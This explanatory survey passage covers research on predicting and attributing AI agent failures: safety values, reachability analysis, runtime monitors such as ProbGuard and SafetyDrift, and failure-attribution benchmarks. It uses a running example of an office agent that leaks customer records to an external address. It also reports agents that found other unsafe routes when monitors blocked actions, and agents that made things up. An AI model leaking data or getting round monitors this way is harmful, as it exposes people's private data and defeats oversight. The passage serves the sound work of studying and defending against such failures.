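Here r is the task reward and Q_safe is the policy's own safety value. When Q_safe is higher than r, the agent can improve its score by doing the task better, but when Q_safe is lower, it can only do so by becoming safer. The operator accounts for disturbances that work against the agent, and it produced almost no violations at test time in simulated control tasks.

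However, Q_safe comes from the 2019 equation, so the safe set is exact only as γ approaches 1, and a state that leads to a leak much later can still look safe. The equation also averages over random outcomes. With margins of +1 and −1 and γ close to 1, a state that leads to a leak four times in ten gets a value of about +0.2 and counts as safe. Q_safe also describes the policy being trained, so a negative value means that this policy would fail, although a better one might not.

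### Dead ends in intensive care

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) looked for *dead ends* in the hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A dead end is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows, though possibly many steps later. In a *rescue state*, some sequence of treatments is certain to lead to recovery, but the doctors still have to find it.

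The records contain too little experimentation to show which treatment is best, so Fatemi and colleagues try to identify treatments to avoid. Their *security condition* is that if a treatment leads to a dead end or immediate death with probability at least λ, a policy should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, a policy should choose a treatment with an 80 percent chance of either outcome no more than 20 percent of the time.

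Checking this directly would require knowing all the dead ends in advance. Fatemi and colleagues instead learn two values, both of which assume the best possible treatment from the next step on:

- Q_D charges −1 for death and nothing otherwise, so −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a.
- Q_R gives +1 for recovery and nothing otherwise, so it is the highest achievable probability of recovery.

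They prove that a policy meets the security condition if it satisfies

π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

The values are undiscounted, which avoids the error in the 2019 equation. Both are estimates from limited data, so the method uses Q_R to confirm each suspected dead end. If they were exact, Q_D alone would be enough. In a small test maze, thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 gave the right boundary for most states even though training was only about 90 percent complete.

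The condition allows the office agent, with an address swap one time in five, to copy the data up to 80 percent of the time, because the risk after copying can't be reduced below 0.2. The agent copies it 60 percent of the time, which is within the limit. It should never pick the external address, but it does so half the time.

In the sepsis records, the method's estimates implied that 12 percent of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. The estimates also showed significant deterioration 4 to 8 hours before doctors intervened. A classifier trained to predict death would have estimated the risk under usual care, so it could not have distinguished patients who were beyond help from those who were likely to die but could still be saved.

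These findings give doctors useful leads to investigate, but they cannot confirm from the records that any patient was beyond help, because nobody observed what the untried treatments would have done. Factors missing from the records may also distort the estimates, for example if doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look worse than their charts suggest.

### Predicting where a model's text will lead

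Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, applied the method to text written by language models. In their system, BRT-Align, each new token is a step, and the state is the model's twentieth-layer representation of the latest token. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets estimates the probability that the text so far is offensive, and the margin is 0.5 minus that probability. A small network learns to predict the lowest margin in the rest of the response, using the 2019 equation. A simpler version learns to predict only the margin of the finished response.

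On Llama2-7b, the version with the 2019 equation correctly identified 98 percent of the responses that turned out offensive and 75 percent of those that did not. The simpler version identified 96 and 84 percent. The false alarms matter because most responses are harmless. On one of the test sets, 14 percent of this model's responses were offensive, and at that rate about six in ten alarms from the first version would be false. It still gave useful warning, on average 7 to 10 tokens before the harmful completion.

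BRT-Align can also steer the model. When the predicted margin gets too low, it tries small random changes to the model's internal state and keeps the one with the best predicted value. Karnik and Bansal tested this on prompts that would otherwise have led to offensive responses. Across five models, the version with the 2019 equation made 54 to 85 percent of the responses inoffensive, compared with 12 to 48 percent for two earlier methods. Some of the text became less coherent. For example, one response included a question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm".

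Steering often prevented harmful completions from states where V was negative, so many of these states were not points of no return, even though Karnik and Bansal describe a harmful completion as inevitable from them. Their V predicts what the model will do if nobody intervenes and it always writes its most probable next token.

This assumption can move the blame to the start of a run. Suppose the office agent were slightly more likely to open the raw records than the aggregate data, and slightly more likely to pick the external address than the internal list. If it always took its most probable action, it would leak every time, so V would be −1 from s0 onwards. If it chose at random with nearly the same probabilities as before, it would still leak in only about 16 percent of runs.

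### A guardrail that looks for a way out

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, point out that most guardrails for language models respond to danger by blocking the output, which does not help if the model is steering a car towards an obstacle. Their guardrail, ReGuard, learns both a monitor and a fallback policy that takes over when the monitor predicts a failure. Its state is the history of the agent's inputs and actions. The margin comes from outcomes in a simulator, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. They trained ReGuard with the 2019 equation, using a language model with one billion parameters.

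In the driving test, the model received a text description of the car's position and surroundings and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. ReGuard's policy reached the goal safely in 77 percent of runs. A version given the simulator's exact state did so in 85 percent, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did so in 40 percent.

ReGuard's monitor was very good at predicting whether the best available policy could still save the car, with an F1 score of 0.99. It was much worse at predicting whether ReGuard's own fallback policy could, and detected only 56 percent of the proposed actions after which the fallback would have failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates the fallback's ability to recover. The optimistic error in the 2019 equation may contribute to this, as may the difference between the best policy and the fallback. To intervene in time, a monitor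 has to allow for that difference.

Pandya and colleagues retrained LlamaGuard, an existing monitor, to recognise actions that would cause an immediate collision, and paired it with a fallback policy that reached the goal 82 percent of the time when it drove alone. The pair did not do substantially better than the unprotected agent, because the monitor often detected the danger after the point of no return, when a collision was already unavoidable.

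In a shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart under a 50-dollar budget by removing at most five items before checkout. An agent that wastes a removal on a cheap item may make the budget impossible to meet several steps before checkout. The ReGuard guardrail succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did the larger GPT-4o, while the small Llama models succeeded from four or five. Eight carts are too few to show much about the difference between ReGuard and GPT-4o.

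### When the agent can always stop

Taken literally, "no action helps" is almost never true of text. A model that is halfway through an insult can still break off, so V would stay positive until the harmful words appeared, and all the blame would fall on the last word. Karnik and Bansal get earlier warnings by assuming that the model carries on as usual, which is the same assumption used for the critic. Pandya and colleagues still ask whether any action could avoid harm, but they apply the question where the world changes without the agent. For example, a car keeps rolling if the model writes nothing. For the office agent, stopping prevents the leak at any point up to s2, but not at s3.

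Whether an action is available can also depend on other people. In another of Pandya and colleagues' tests, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, with the correct steering action supplied in its prompt. When it stepped in only at risky moments, the share of failed runs fell from 55 to 25 percent. With a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent, the share fell from 68 to 57 percent. The same position on the road can therefore be recoverable with one driver but not with another, and an investigator who ignored this would blame the adviser for not using an option it never had.

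If the margin comes from a learned classifier, V is only as good as that classifier. In Karnik and Bansal's experiments, the same classifier supplied the margin and judged the steered responses, so the results don't show whether people would have found those responses acceptable. Searching for a high V can also favour text that the classifier misjudges. A polite message containing customer records would pass a test for offensive language at every step, so V would never mark a point of no return.

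Tabbara and colleagues address part of this problem with a filter for robot arms that takes as input a safety rule the user states in words. The same scene can then have different values under different rules. The filter reduced violations and transferred partially to rules it wasn't trained on. Changing the rule can therefore change which decision is blamed, just as it moved the annotators' landmarks in the office agent's run.

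They also tested eleven models that interpret images and text as possible sources of the margin. Each model classifies whether the rule has been broken in the scene, and its answer becomes a fixed positive or negative number. If those numbers are +1 and −1, this is the same two-valued margin as in the office example. Their training target is the 2019 equation, so with γ = 0.9, a filter trained on perfect labels would still give a positive value to a state from which a spill was certain to happen seven steps later. The filter only allows actions whose value is above a small positive threshold, but with these numbers a threshold of 0.1 would extend the warning by only one step.

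## Working backward from the violation through a model of the system

The accuracy of a learned safety value depends on the data it was learned from. But if engineers can write down a system's states and the possible transitions between them, a program can work out exactly which states lead to a violation, including states that no recorded run has visited. This model doesn't need probabilities. For the office agent, it is a list of states and, for each one, the states that can come next.

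A program can search such a model forward from the start or backward from the failure. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes forward search as mainly useful for checking a system from one particular starting point, and backward search as showing in general which states are safe. Backward search suits an investigator better because they have to judge every state in the failed run.

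### Adding predecessors until nothing changes

To find the states that *can reach* a violation, the program takes three steps:

1. Start with a set that contains only the failure states.
2. Add every state that has at least one transition into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

The final set is a *fixed point*, because another round would leave it unchanged. Every round but the last adds at least one state, so the search of a finite model always ends.

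To find the states that *cannot avoid* a violation, the program adds an unfinished state only if all of its transitions lead into the set. The table shows both searches for the office agent.

| Round | Added to the can-reach set | Added to the cannot-avoid set |
|---|---|---|
| Start | F | F |
| 1 | s3 | s3 |
| 2 | s2 | Nothing, because s2 also leads to the internal list |
| 3 | s1 | |
| 4 | s0 | |
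| 5 | Nothing | |

Each of the three choices in the failed run kept the agent in the can-reach set, and each had an alternative that led out of it permanently. These are the same three choices that pass the but-for test. The agent enters the cannot-avoid set when it picks the external address, which is also the point of no return according to the reachability values.

Both searches ignore who makes each choice. To find the states from which the agent can't guarantee a safe ending, the program must add a state when every available action has at least one outcome in the set. With a mail program that can swap addresses, that rule adds s2 and then stops, which matches the worst-case reachability values.

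### A program worked backward from its assertion

For software, nobody has to list the states. In the 1970s the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced the *weakest precondition*, the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees that a program finishes and that a chosen condition holds afterwards. Suppose these three lines count the customer names that a message exposes to outsiders:

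```
exposed := names − redacted
exposed := exposed + attached
leaked  := exposed × outsiders
```

The assertion at the end is leaked = 0. To move a condition back past an assignment, replace the variable on the left with the expression on the right:

| Point in the program | Condition that guarantees leaked = 0 |
|---|---|
| Before line 3 | exposed × outsiders = 0 |
| Before line 2 | (exposed + attached) × outsiders = 0 |
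| Before line 1 | (names − redacted + attached) × outsiders = 0 |

The program can't redact more names than there are, so the message is safe in exactly two cases. Either it has no outside recipients, or the program has redacted every name and the attachment contains none. This result took three substitutions to derive and covers every possible input.

Suppose a message has 40 names, all redacted, an attachment with 5 more, and one outside recipient. It leaks 5 names. The condition is false before line 1 and stays false at every later point, because a program without choices can't change whether a run will be safe. No line makes the leak unavoidable, so an investigator has to blame the inputs or the programmer who put the redaction step before the attachment step.

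If an agent chooses the attachment at line 2, the condition before that line has to hold for every attachment the agent could choose. The states that fail this stricter condition are the ones that can reach a leak. Loops are harder because someone usually has to find a property that holds on every pass through the loop.

### Too many states

A model with 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and one with 60 has more than a billion billion. This growth is known as *state explosion*. Engineers usually deal with it by merging states that differ only in some detail. The merged state keeps all the transitions of its members, so the model contains every real path and possibly some that the system can't take. The merged model therefore gives an *over-approximation* of the states that can reach failure.

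A proof of safety still holds after states are merged, because if the starting state can't reach failure even with the extra paths, it can't do so in reality. Merging does make blame less reliable. Suppose the office model leaves out whether a draft is redacted. The raw and redacted drafts become a single state from which a leak is possible, so an agent that redacts the data seems to enter a dangerous state.

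Merging has the opposite effect on the cannot-avoid set. When a raw message in the queue merges with a redacted one, the merged state can end safely, so s3 drops out of the set. An investigator can therefore trust a result from this kind of model that a state can't reach failure or can't avoid it, but not a result that a state can reach failure or can avoid it. A *model checker*, a program that tests a model against a temporal-logic rule, typically also returns a run that breaks the rule. Someone has to check that the run is possible in the real system before using it to calculate shares of responsibility.

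The model of the system can also be wrong from the start. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, reports a benchmark in which language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language. Only 25 to 34 percent of the translations had the right meaning.

### Controllers that are neural networks

When a neural network chooses the actions, working backward even one step is difficult. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, give two reasons. A common type of artificial neuron outputs 0 for every negative input, so an output of 0 has infinitely many possible causes. The network's weight matrices also often can't be inverted. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that finding the exact set of inputs that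 produce a given set of outputs is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

Rober and colleagues trace a failure back to earlier states without running the network backward. They first find the states from which some permitted action leads to the failure, regardless of which action the network would choose. Then they run the network forward on those states to bound its actions, and keep only the states from which an action within those bounds leads to the failure.

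*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) points out that the larger set, which ignores the controller, is still useful when the controller is a black box. Blame can fall very differently depending on which set is used. If the office agent never picked the external address, the larger set would still contain s0 to s3, but the set for its actual policy would contain only s3.

In one of Rober and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot had to drive around an obstacle. It passed above the obstacle from some starting positions and below it from others. The forward analysis drew a single region around both routes, and because that region also covered the obstacle, the analysis couldn't prove the robot safe. The backward analysis proved it safe in two seconds. With a deliberately faulty controller, the backward sets grew until they included the starting positions.

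The backward sets for another version of the robot extended to the right of the obstacle, which revealed a flaw. The network gave headings as angles from 0 to 2π, where 0 and 2π both mean "right". Just above a certain line it was supposed to output an angle near 0, and just below it an angle near 2π. But the network's output changes continuously, so somewhere in between it had to output π, which sent the robot left into the obstacle. The robot was safe from its planned starting positions only because the flaw lay on the other side of the obstacle. The backward analysis had traced a possible collision to a decision, made before training began, about how to represent angles.

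Over-approximation can be severe here too. In a test with only two state variables, the region that Rober and colleagues' recommended method flagged several steps back was 5.7 times the area of the smallest box around the true set, so more than four-fifths of it lay outside that set. On an aircraft model with six state variables, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues later obtained regions more than 2,900 times smaller than those of an earlier method (*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, 2026).

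Akinwande and colleagues also compute *inner* sets, which contain only states from which the system must reach the target whatever the disturbances. They use these to prove that a system reaches its goal, but with a failure as the target, the same calculation would find states from which the controller is certain to fail. States outside the outer set would be shown to be safe, and those between the two sets would remain undecided. For the aircraft, computing inner sets only five steps back took between one and a half and five hours.

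*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, November 2026) presented a method that computes inner and outer sets together. The method works on networks built from a particular kind of polynomial, and it splits the input region where doing so should most narrow the gap between the sets. Albool and Shoukry applied it to approximations of a simulated running robot's control loop and of part of a small language model. The guarantees cover those approximations, but only experiments support the match between the approximations and the original systems.

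### ProbGuard: learning the model from logs

Nobody can write down all the transitions of a language-model agent, but developers can estimate some of them from its logs. They usually get a *Markov chain*, which gives the probability of moving from the current state to each possible next state. The chain doesn't list actions separately because its probabilities already include how the agent tends to act. *Probabilistic model checking* then computes how likely the chain is to satisfy a temporal-logic rule, using the same backward calculation that gave 0.15, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 for the office agent.

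Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) built the monitor *ProbGuard* this way. For a household robot, each state is a set of yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. ProbGuard counts how often each state follows another in the logs. It also adds 1 to the count of every physically possible transition, so that one missing from the logs doesn't get a probability of zero. When the chance of staying safe falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

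The method comes with a guarantee about the estimated probability p̂ of staying safe:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here p is the true probability. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth, provided the developer has collected enough runs. The number of runs needed depends on how much the chain magnifies small errors. In the household models, an error in one transition could be magnified up to 481 times in the final probability, so every transition in the worst model had to be accurate to about 0.0002.

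The full guarantee would have required between 530 and about 100,000 runs for each household task. For driving, the magnification was at least ten million, so Wang, Poskitt and colleagues switched to a weaker guarantee that required 185 to 1,016 runs. Their experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, so neither guarantee applies to the models they tested. Both guarantees also hold only if the yes-or-no answers capture everything relevant to safety.

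| Household agent | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warning in the prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

The warnings cut unsafe runs by about two-thirds, while the agent still completed most of the tasks it had completed before. The driving results are less impressive. ProbGuard gave some warning before every violation in seven scenarios. With the threshold at 0.7, the warnings came up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but every safe scenario also set off the alarm. At 0.3 there were no false alarms, and the warnings ranged from 15.8 seconds down to a hundredth of a second.

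Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety in agents, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They give the lowest certainty grade to seven of the nine main claims in the field. In one study they review, monitors blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A chain learned from unmonitored runs may not include those routes.

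### SafetyDrift: when violation looks certain

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) describe a failure very like the office agent's. They recorded 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks. They define the agent's state by the most sensitive data it has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules assign each state one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

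"Violated" is an *absorbing* state, which a run can't leave. The chance of ending in an absorbing state has a closed formula:

N = (I − Q)⁻¹, B = N · R

Q contains the probabilities of moving between non-absorbing states, R contains the probabilities of moving directly from a non-absorbing state to an absorbing one, and I is the identity matrix. N gives the average number of visits to each state. Starting from s0, the office agent makes an average of 0.5 visits to s1, 0.3 to s2 and 0.15 to s3. Every visit to s3 ends in a leak, so the chance of a leak is 0.15, as before.

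For SafetyDrift, the formula gives a probability of 1 from every level, and Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that every agent eventually violates safety if left unsupervised. This follows from how they defined the states, because their chain has no state for finishing a task safely and the risk level never falls, so a violation is the only possible ending. The office agent would also be certain to leak eventually if every safe ending led straight to another identical request. The leak would come after 6.7 requests on average.

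171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation. A violation takes 11 to 14 steps on average under the published transition probabilities, depending on the starting level, but the average run lasted 8.3 steps. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that agents normally finish and stop, and base their monitor on the chance of a violation within five steps.

| Task type | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
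|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 of 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
| Data handling | 80 of 100 | 56 to 67% |
| System administration | 4 of 90 | Below 5% |
| Code debugging | 2 of 67 | Below 5% |

Dhodapkar and Pishori call a state a **point of no return** if the chance of a violation within five steps is above 85 percent. A violation is then likely but not inevitable. If the office agent picked the external address 90 percent of the time, s2 would qualify, even though the agent could still pick the internal list. In the communication tasks, every run ended in a violation, so the threshold only separates violations that came soon from those that came later. Without safe runs for comparison, we can't tell from the data which step made the difference.

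The violation labels depend on which tool the agent used and what it had read, not on what it sent. An agent that reads sensitive records, redacts them properly and emails the result can therefore be labeled as violating. Dhodapkar and Pishori say this may have inflated the violation rate for communication tasks. Suppose the office agent ends every run by sending an email. Every run in which it opened the raw records would then count as a violation, raising the violation rate from 15 percent to half of all runs. All the blame would move to the agent's first choice, because opening the records would make a violation certain.

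When the researchers combined all four task types, the chance of a violation within five steps was 46 percent from "mild" states but only 30 percent from "critical" ones, even though the higher levels were riskier within each type. The reversal occurs largely because mild states came disproportionately from communication tasks, where every run failed, while critical states came from all four types. An investigator using the combined model would wrongly conclude that an agent moving from mild to critical had made the run safer.

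The monitor uses a separate chain for each task type. On 72 test runs, it detected 94.7 percent of the violations (36 of 38), with false alarms on 11.8 percent of safe runs (4 of 34). It gave 3.7 steps of warning on average. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6 percent of the violations, with false alarms on 38.2 percent of safe runs.

But the task type alone may explain the monitor's score. The test set had roughly the same mix of tasks and violations as the full data, which implies about 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 with violations. A rule that flagged every run of these two types before the agent did anything would also catch 36 of 38 violations and raise 4 false alarms. So the result is good evidence that some kinds of task are riskier than others, at least under these labels, but weak evidence that the chain can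 distinguish a dangerous run from a harmless one of the same type, which an investigator would need.

### A tree of possible continuations

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a model of how it generates text doesn't have to be learned from logs. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) treats the text so far as a state and each possible next token as a transition. The full tree grows exponentially, so the method keeps only the most probable tokens at each step.

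*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes et al., 2026) uses the same kind of tree to estimate how likely a response is to become harmful. A second model judges the text at the end of each branch. Backward induction can then give each earlier point a probability of harm by averaging over the branches that follow it. The rise in this probability when a token is added shows how much that token contributed, as with a critic.

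The discarded branches count as unknown. If harmful endings have a total probability of 0.1 and the discarded branches 0.2, the true probability of harm is between 0.1 and 0.3, assuming the judge is right. Some of Kapoor and colleagues' experiments used two tokens at each step and a depth of eight, which gives a tree with at most 256 endings. That is enough to study the opening words of a response, but an agent's run can contain more than 100,000 tokens. Many of those tokens come from tools and other people, and the model's probabilities don't show what those tools and people will send back.

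## Finding the decisive step by reading the transcript

Developers of language-model agents rarely have a formal model of the system, but they do have a transcript of each run. They can read it themselves, or have a language model read it, to look for where the run went wrong.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, made finding the decisive step a scored task. Their dataset, *Who&When*, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of language-model agents working together. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The labeling took about 85 hours of work, according to *AgentDrift* (2026), a later benchmark of hijacked agents.

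### The earliest correction that works

Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the run that results from replacing a mistaken action at step i with a correct one and letting the rest unfold from there. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction rescues the run:

i* = min{ i : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0 }

The responsible agent is whichever one acted at step i*.

In the office agent's failed run, any one of three corrections would have prevented the leak: opening the aggregate data instead of the raw records, redacting the records, or picking the internal list. Under the rule, the earliest mistake is the decisive step, so here it is opening the raw records. The rule only breaks the tie and doesn't identify the main cause, since opening the raw records raised the chance of a leak less than either of the other two mistakes.

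The formula identifies no step when no single correction would prevent the failure. If two agents had each emailed the raw data to an outsider, correcting either email alone would still leave a leak. For such cases, Wang, Wang and colleagues (*DCFA*, 2026) choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most.

The labels also depend on the experts' judgment of how a corrected run would have continued. The experts did not rerun the agent, which might have made a new mistake after the correction.

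### Three ways to ask

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways for a model to find the decisive step. It can read the whole log and name the agent and step, read one step at a time and stop at the first one it considers decisive, or bisect the log, as an annotator would when searching for an irreversible violation.

Bisection is less suited to finding a decisive mistake. At each stage, the model has to choose which half of the transcript contains the mistake, even though its effects may appear only in the other half. A wrong choice excludes the mistake from the rest of the search. A 64-step run requires six choices, and if each were independently right 80 percent of the time, the search would find the step in only about 26 percent of runs.

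In 2025, the best method for finding the decisive step was going through the transcript step by step, which named the right step 14.2 percent of the time. Models named the right agent in roughly half of the runs. On the longer logs of TraceElephant, a benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reading everything at once worked better, finding the step in 28 percent of runs, compared with 17 percent for going step by step and 13 percent for bisection. Chen and colleagues suspect that the step-by-step prompts grew too long for the models to use well.

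### Following an error through the run

A failed run often contains several steps that look wrong. Some of these errors get corrected later, and others only pass on an earlier error. Newer methods therefore have the model first work out which earlier outputs each step used, and then pick the decisive step.

In DCFA, the model lists suspicious steps and builds a graph around them. It draws an arrow from one step to another only if the first came earlier and was both necessary and sufficient for the second. It then picks a suspect and tests the neighbouring steps with hypothetical corrections. Each hypothetical run consists of corrected steps up to a certain point, followed by the original steps. For the office agent, correcting only the first step gives a transcript in which the agent opens the aggregate data and then copies raw records it never opened. The model has to predict how such a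 run would end, so the test's reliability depends on the accuracy of that prediction.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and works backward through the information that step used. In the office run, it would trace the customer names from the outgoing message to the draft and then to the raw records. The model then works forward, marking where an error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected. It separately looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and the model judges which repair would have prevented the failure.

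The table gives accuracy on Who&When in percent. The shorter runs average about 9 steps and the longer ones about 29. CHIEF is an earlier method that also uses a graph.

| Method | Agent, shorter runs | Step, shorter runs | Agent, longer runs | Step, longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29 | 19 | 12 | 4 |
| Whole log, GPT-4o | 60 | 16 | 48 | 5 |
| CHIEF | 69 | 46 | 72 | 29 |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | 67 | 50 | 74 | 33 |
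| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65 | 52 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 62 | 46 | 79 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 67 | 51 | 82 | 36 |

Tracing how errors spread clearly helps GPT-4o. When Liao and colleagues removed this tracing from EMFA and kept only the search for loops, step accuracy fell to 13 percent on the shorter runs and 2 percent on the longer ones. EMFA's lead over CHIEF is less convincing, since on the longer runs it amounts to two runs out of 58.

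The last three rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026). When simply asked, the newer models in these rows do about as well as GPT-4o does with EMFA. The comparison is rough because the percentages imply that the test set has only 28 of the longer runs, so each one changes the score by 3.6 points.

### Whether models know more than they answer

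Zheng and colleagues also trained *linear probes* on seven small open models, with at most 7 billion parameters each. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations at each step to score how likely that step is to be the decisive one. With Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 48 percent of the shorter runs, while asking the same model found it in 14 percent at best. They conclude that models' activations contain information about the failing step that doesn't appear in their answers.

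The researchers then tried to get the model to use that information. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text, tend to focus on the failing step. The researchers chose a step by a vote among these heads and fed the result into the heads that most influence the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's step accuracy on the shorter runs to 30 percent.

However, the probe was trained on labelled runs, so it could learn which kinds of step the experts tended to mark, while the model had to answer without that training. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the labelling conventions of Who&When rather than hidden knowledge of what went wrong.

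### What the log leaves out

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote, but only part of the input it was responding to. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes it impossible to attribute the failure reliably in at least 21 percent of the runs. TraceElephant has 220 failed runs with the full inputs, settings and tool records, and developers can rerun the systems.

| What the model received | Right agent | Right step |
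|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full logs | 66% | 30% |
| Full logs and the ability to rerun | 67% | 33% |

In these tests, the model also had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, step accuracy with full logs fell from 30 to 26 percent.

Reading a transcript is also less reliable when the decisive step came early, long before the harm. In tests on Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, models found 52 percent of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8 percent in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning error may not show until something fails later.

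### The first mistake or the last chance

TraceElephant and Who&When don't ask for the same step. Chen and colleagues define the failure step as the first one after which every possible continuation fails:

t* = min{ t : every feasible continuation of the first t steps fails }

Under this definition, the decisive step in the office agent's run is choosing the external address, because that choice leads to the point of no return. Under Who&When's definition, the decisive step is opening the records, so a model that gave the same answer on both benchmarks would be wrong on one.

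Chen and colleagues also consider who was supposed to catch a mistake. Suppose the company adds a review agent that reads every message in the queue and can stop it. The external address then no longer makes the leak inevitable, and the blame moves to the reviewer that lets the message through. Under Who&When's rule, the blame stays on the step that opened the records. A developer retraining the office agent needs to know about its first mistake, while one investigating why the safeguards failed needs to know about the missed check.

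TraceElephant's definition is hard to apply from a log because a log shows only one of the possible continuations. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, therefore calls errors only "empirically unrecoverable", meaning that the researchers never saw the agent recover from them. Before discussing their labels, TraceElephant's annotators reached an agreement of 0.64 on the step and 0.72 on the agent, on a kappa-like scale.

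*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares models' answers with several expert opinions on each run instead of a single correct answer. It argues that models score poorly largely because benchmarks accept only one answer. That is plausible for runs like the office agent's, where a model that blames the copying has named a real cause. But it doesn't explain errors on runs that have only one cause, and accepting more answers also makes a guess more likely to be marked correct.

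### Scoring well without reading

A model can score well on some benchmarks without analyzing the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a rule that always picks the last step as the decisive one. On three sets of failed runs by airline and retail customer-service agents, the rule was right 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time.

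The rule works there because most of the failures are omissions, where the agent gives up and passes the customer to a person even though it could still have finished the task. No step made the failure inevitable, so by convention the label goes on the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures and found only 66 with a step after which the agent could no longer complete the task. These steps were usually in the middle of the run, and on those 66 failures the best rule based on position did little better than chance.

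The same convention can give a careful reader a low score. On one airline set, a Mistral model found the labelled step in 41 percent of runs, and in 85 percent once its instructions included the rule that giving up counted as the decisive step.

The shortcut is much weaker on Who&When. Always naming the last step is right in 12 percent of the longer runs, and always naming the first is right in 16 percent of the shorter ones. On one of the two sets, this still beats the best result in the original paper. Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the score of the best such rule from every reported accuracy. Several published systems still score well above these rules, with the best reaching 52 percent on the shorter runs.

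*Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor from 2026, injects errors at known steps instead of relying on experts to find them. Its builders replay the start of a successful run exactly, add an error at a chosen step and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep the altered run only if it fails. The dataset contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 existing benchmarks, with 18 types of error. Its labels of the decisive step have a firmer basis than an expert's guess, because the builders have seen each run succeed without the error.

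But it can differ from the Who&When label for the same transcript. Suppose the builders take safe runs of the office agent and inject each of its three bad choices equally often. Injecting the choice to open the raw records leads to a leak 30 percent of the time, injecting the choice to copy them 50 percent, and injecting the external address every time. All the leaking runs have the same transcript, but the label is the external address in 56 percent of them, copying in 28 percent and opening in 17 percent. No reader could match the label more than 56 percent of the time, and a model could reach that score by always naming the last choice, the external address.

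Injected errors can also look out of place. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports cues in Who&When Pro that make the labels predictable without checking steps against each other. Models trained for this task could have a similar problem. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model that found the faulty step in 63 percent of runs on the TracerTraj benchmark, compared with 21 percent for a language model shown the whole log. Some training data of this kind also comes from injected errors, so part of that lead may come from recognising the injection. *ReplayRCA* (2026) avoids labels by scoring a diagnosis on whether acting on it fixes the run.

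### From wrong answers to unsafe acts

Most failures in these benchmarks are wrong answers or unfinished tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs, most of them from Who&When, to the earliest step that put them off course. In 26 percent of the runs, an agent had made something up.

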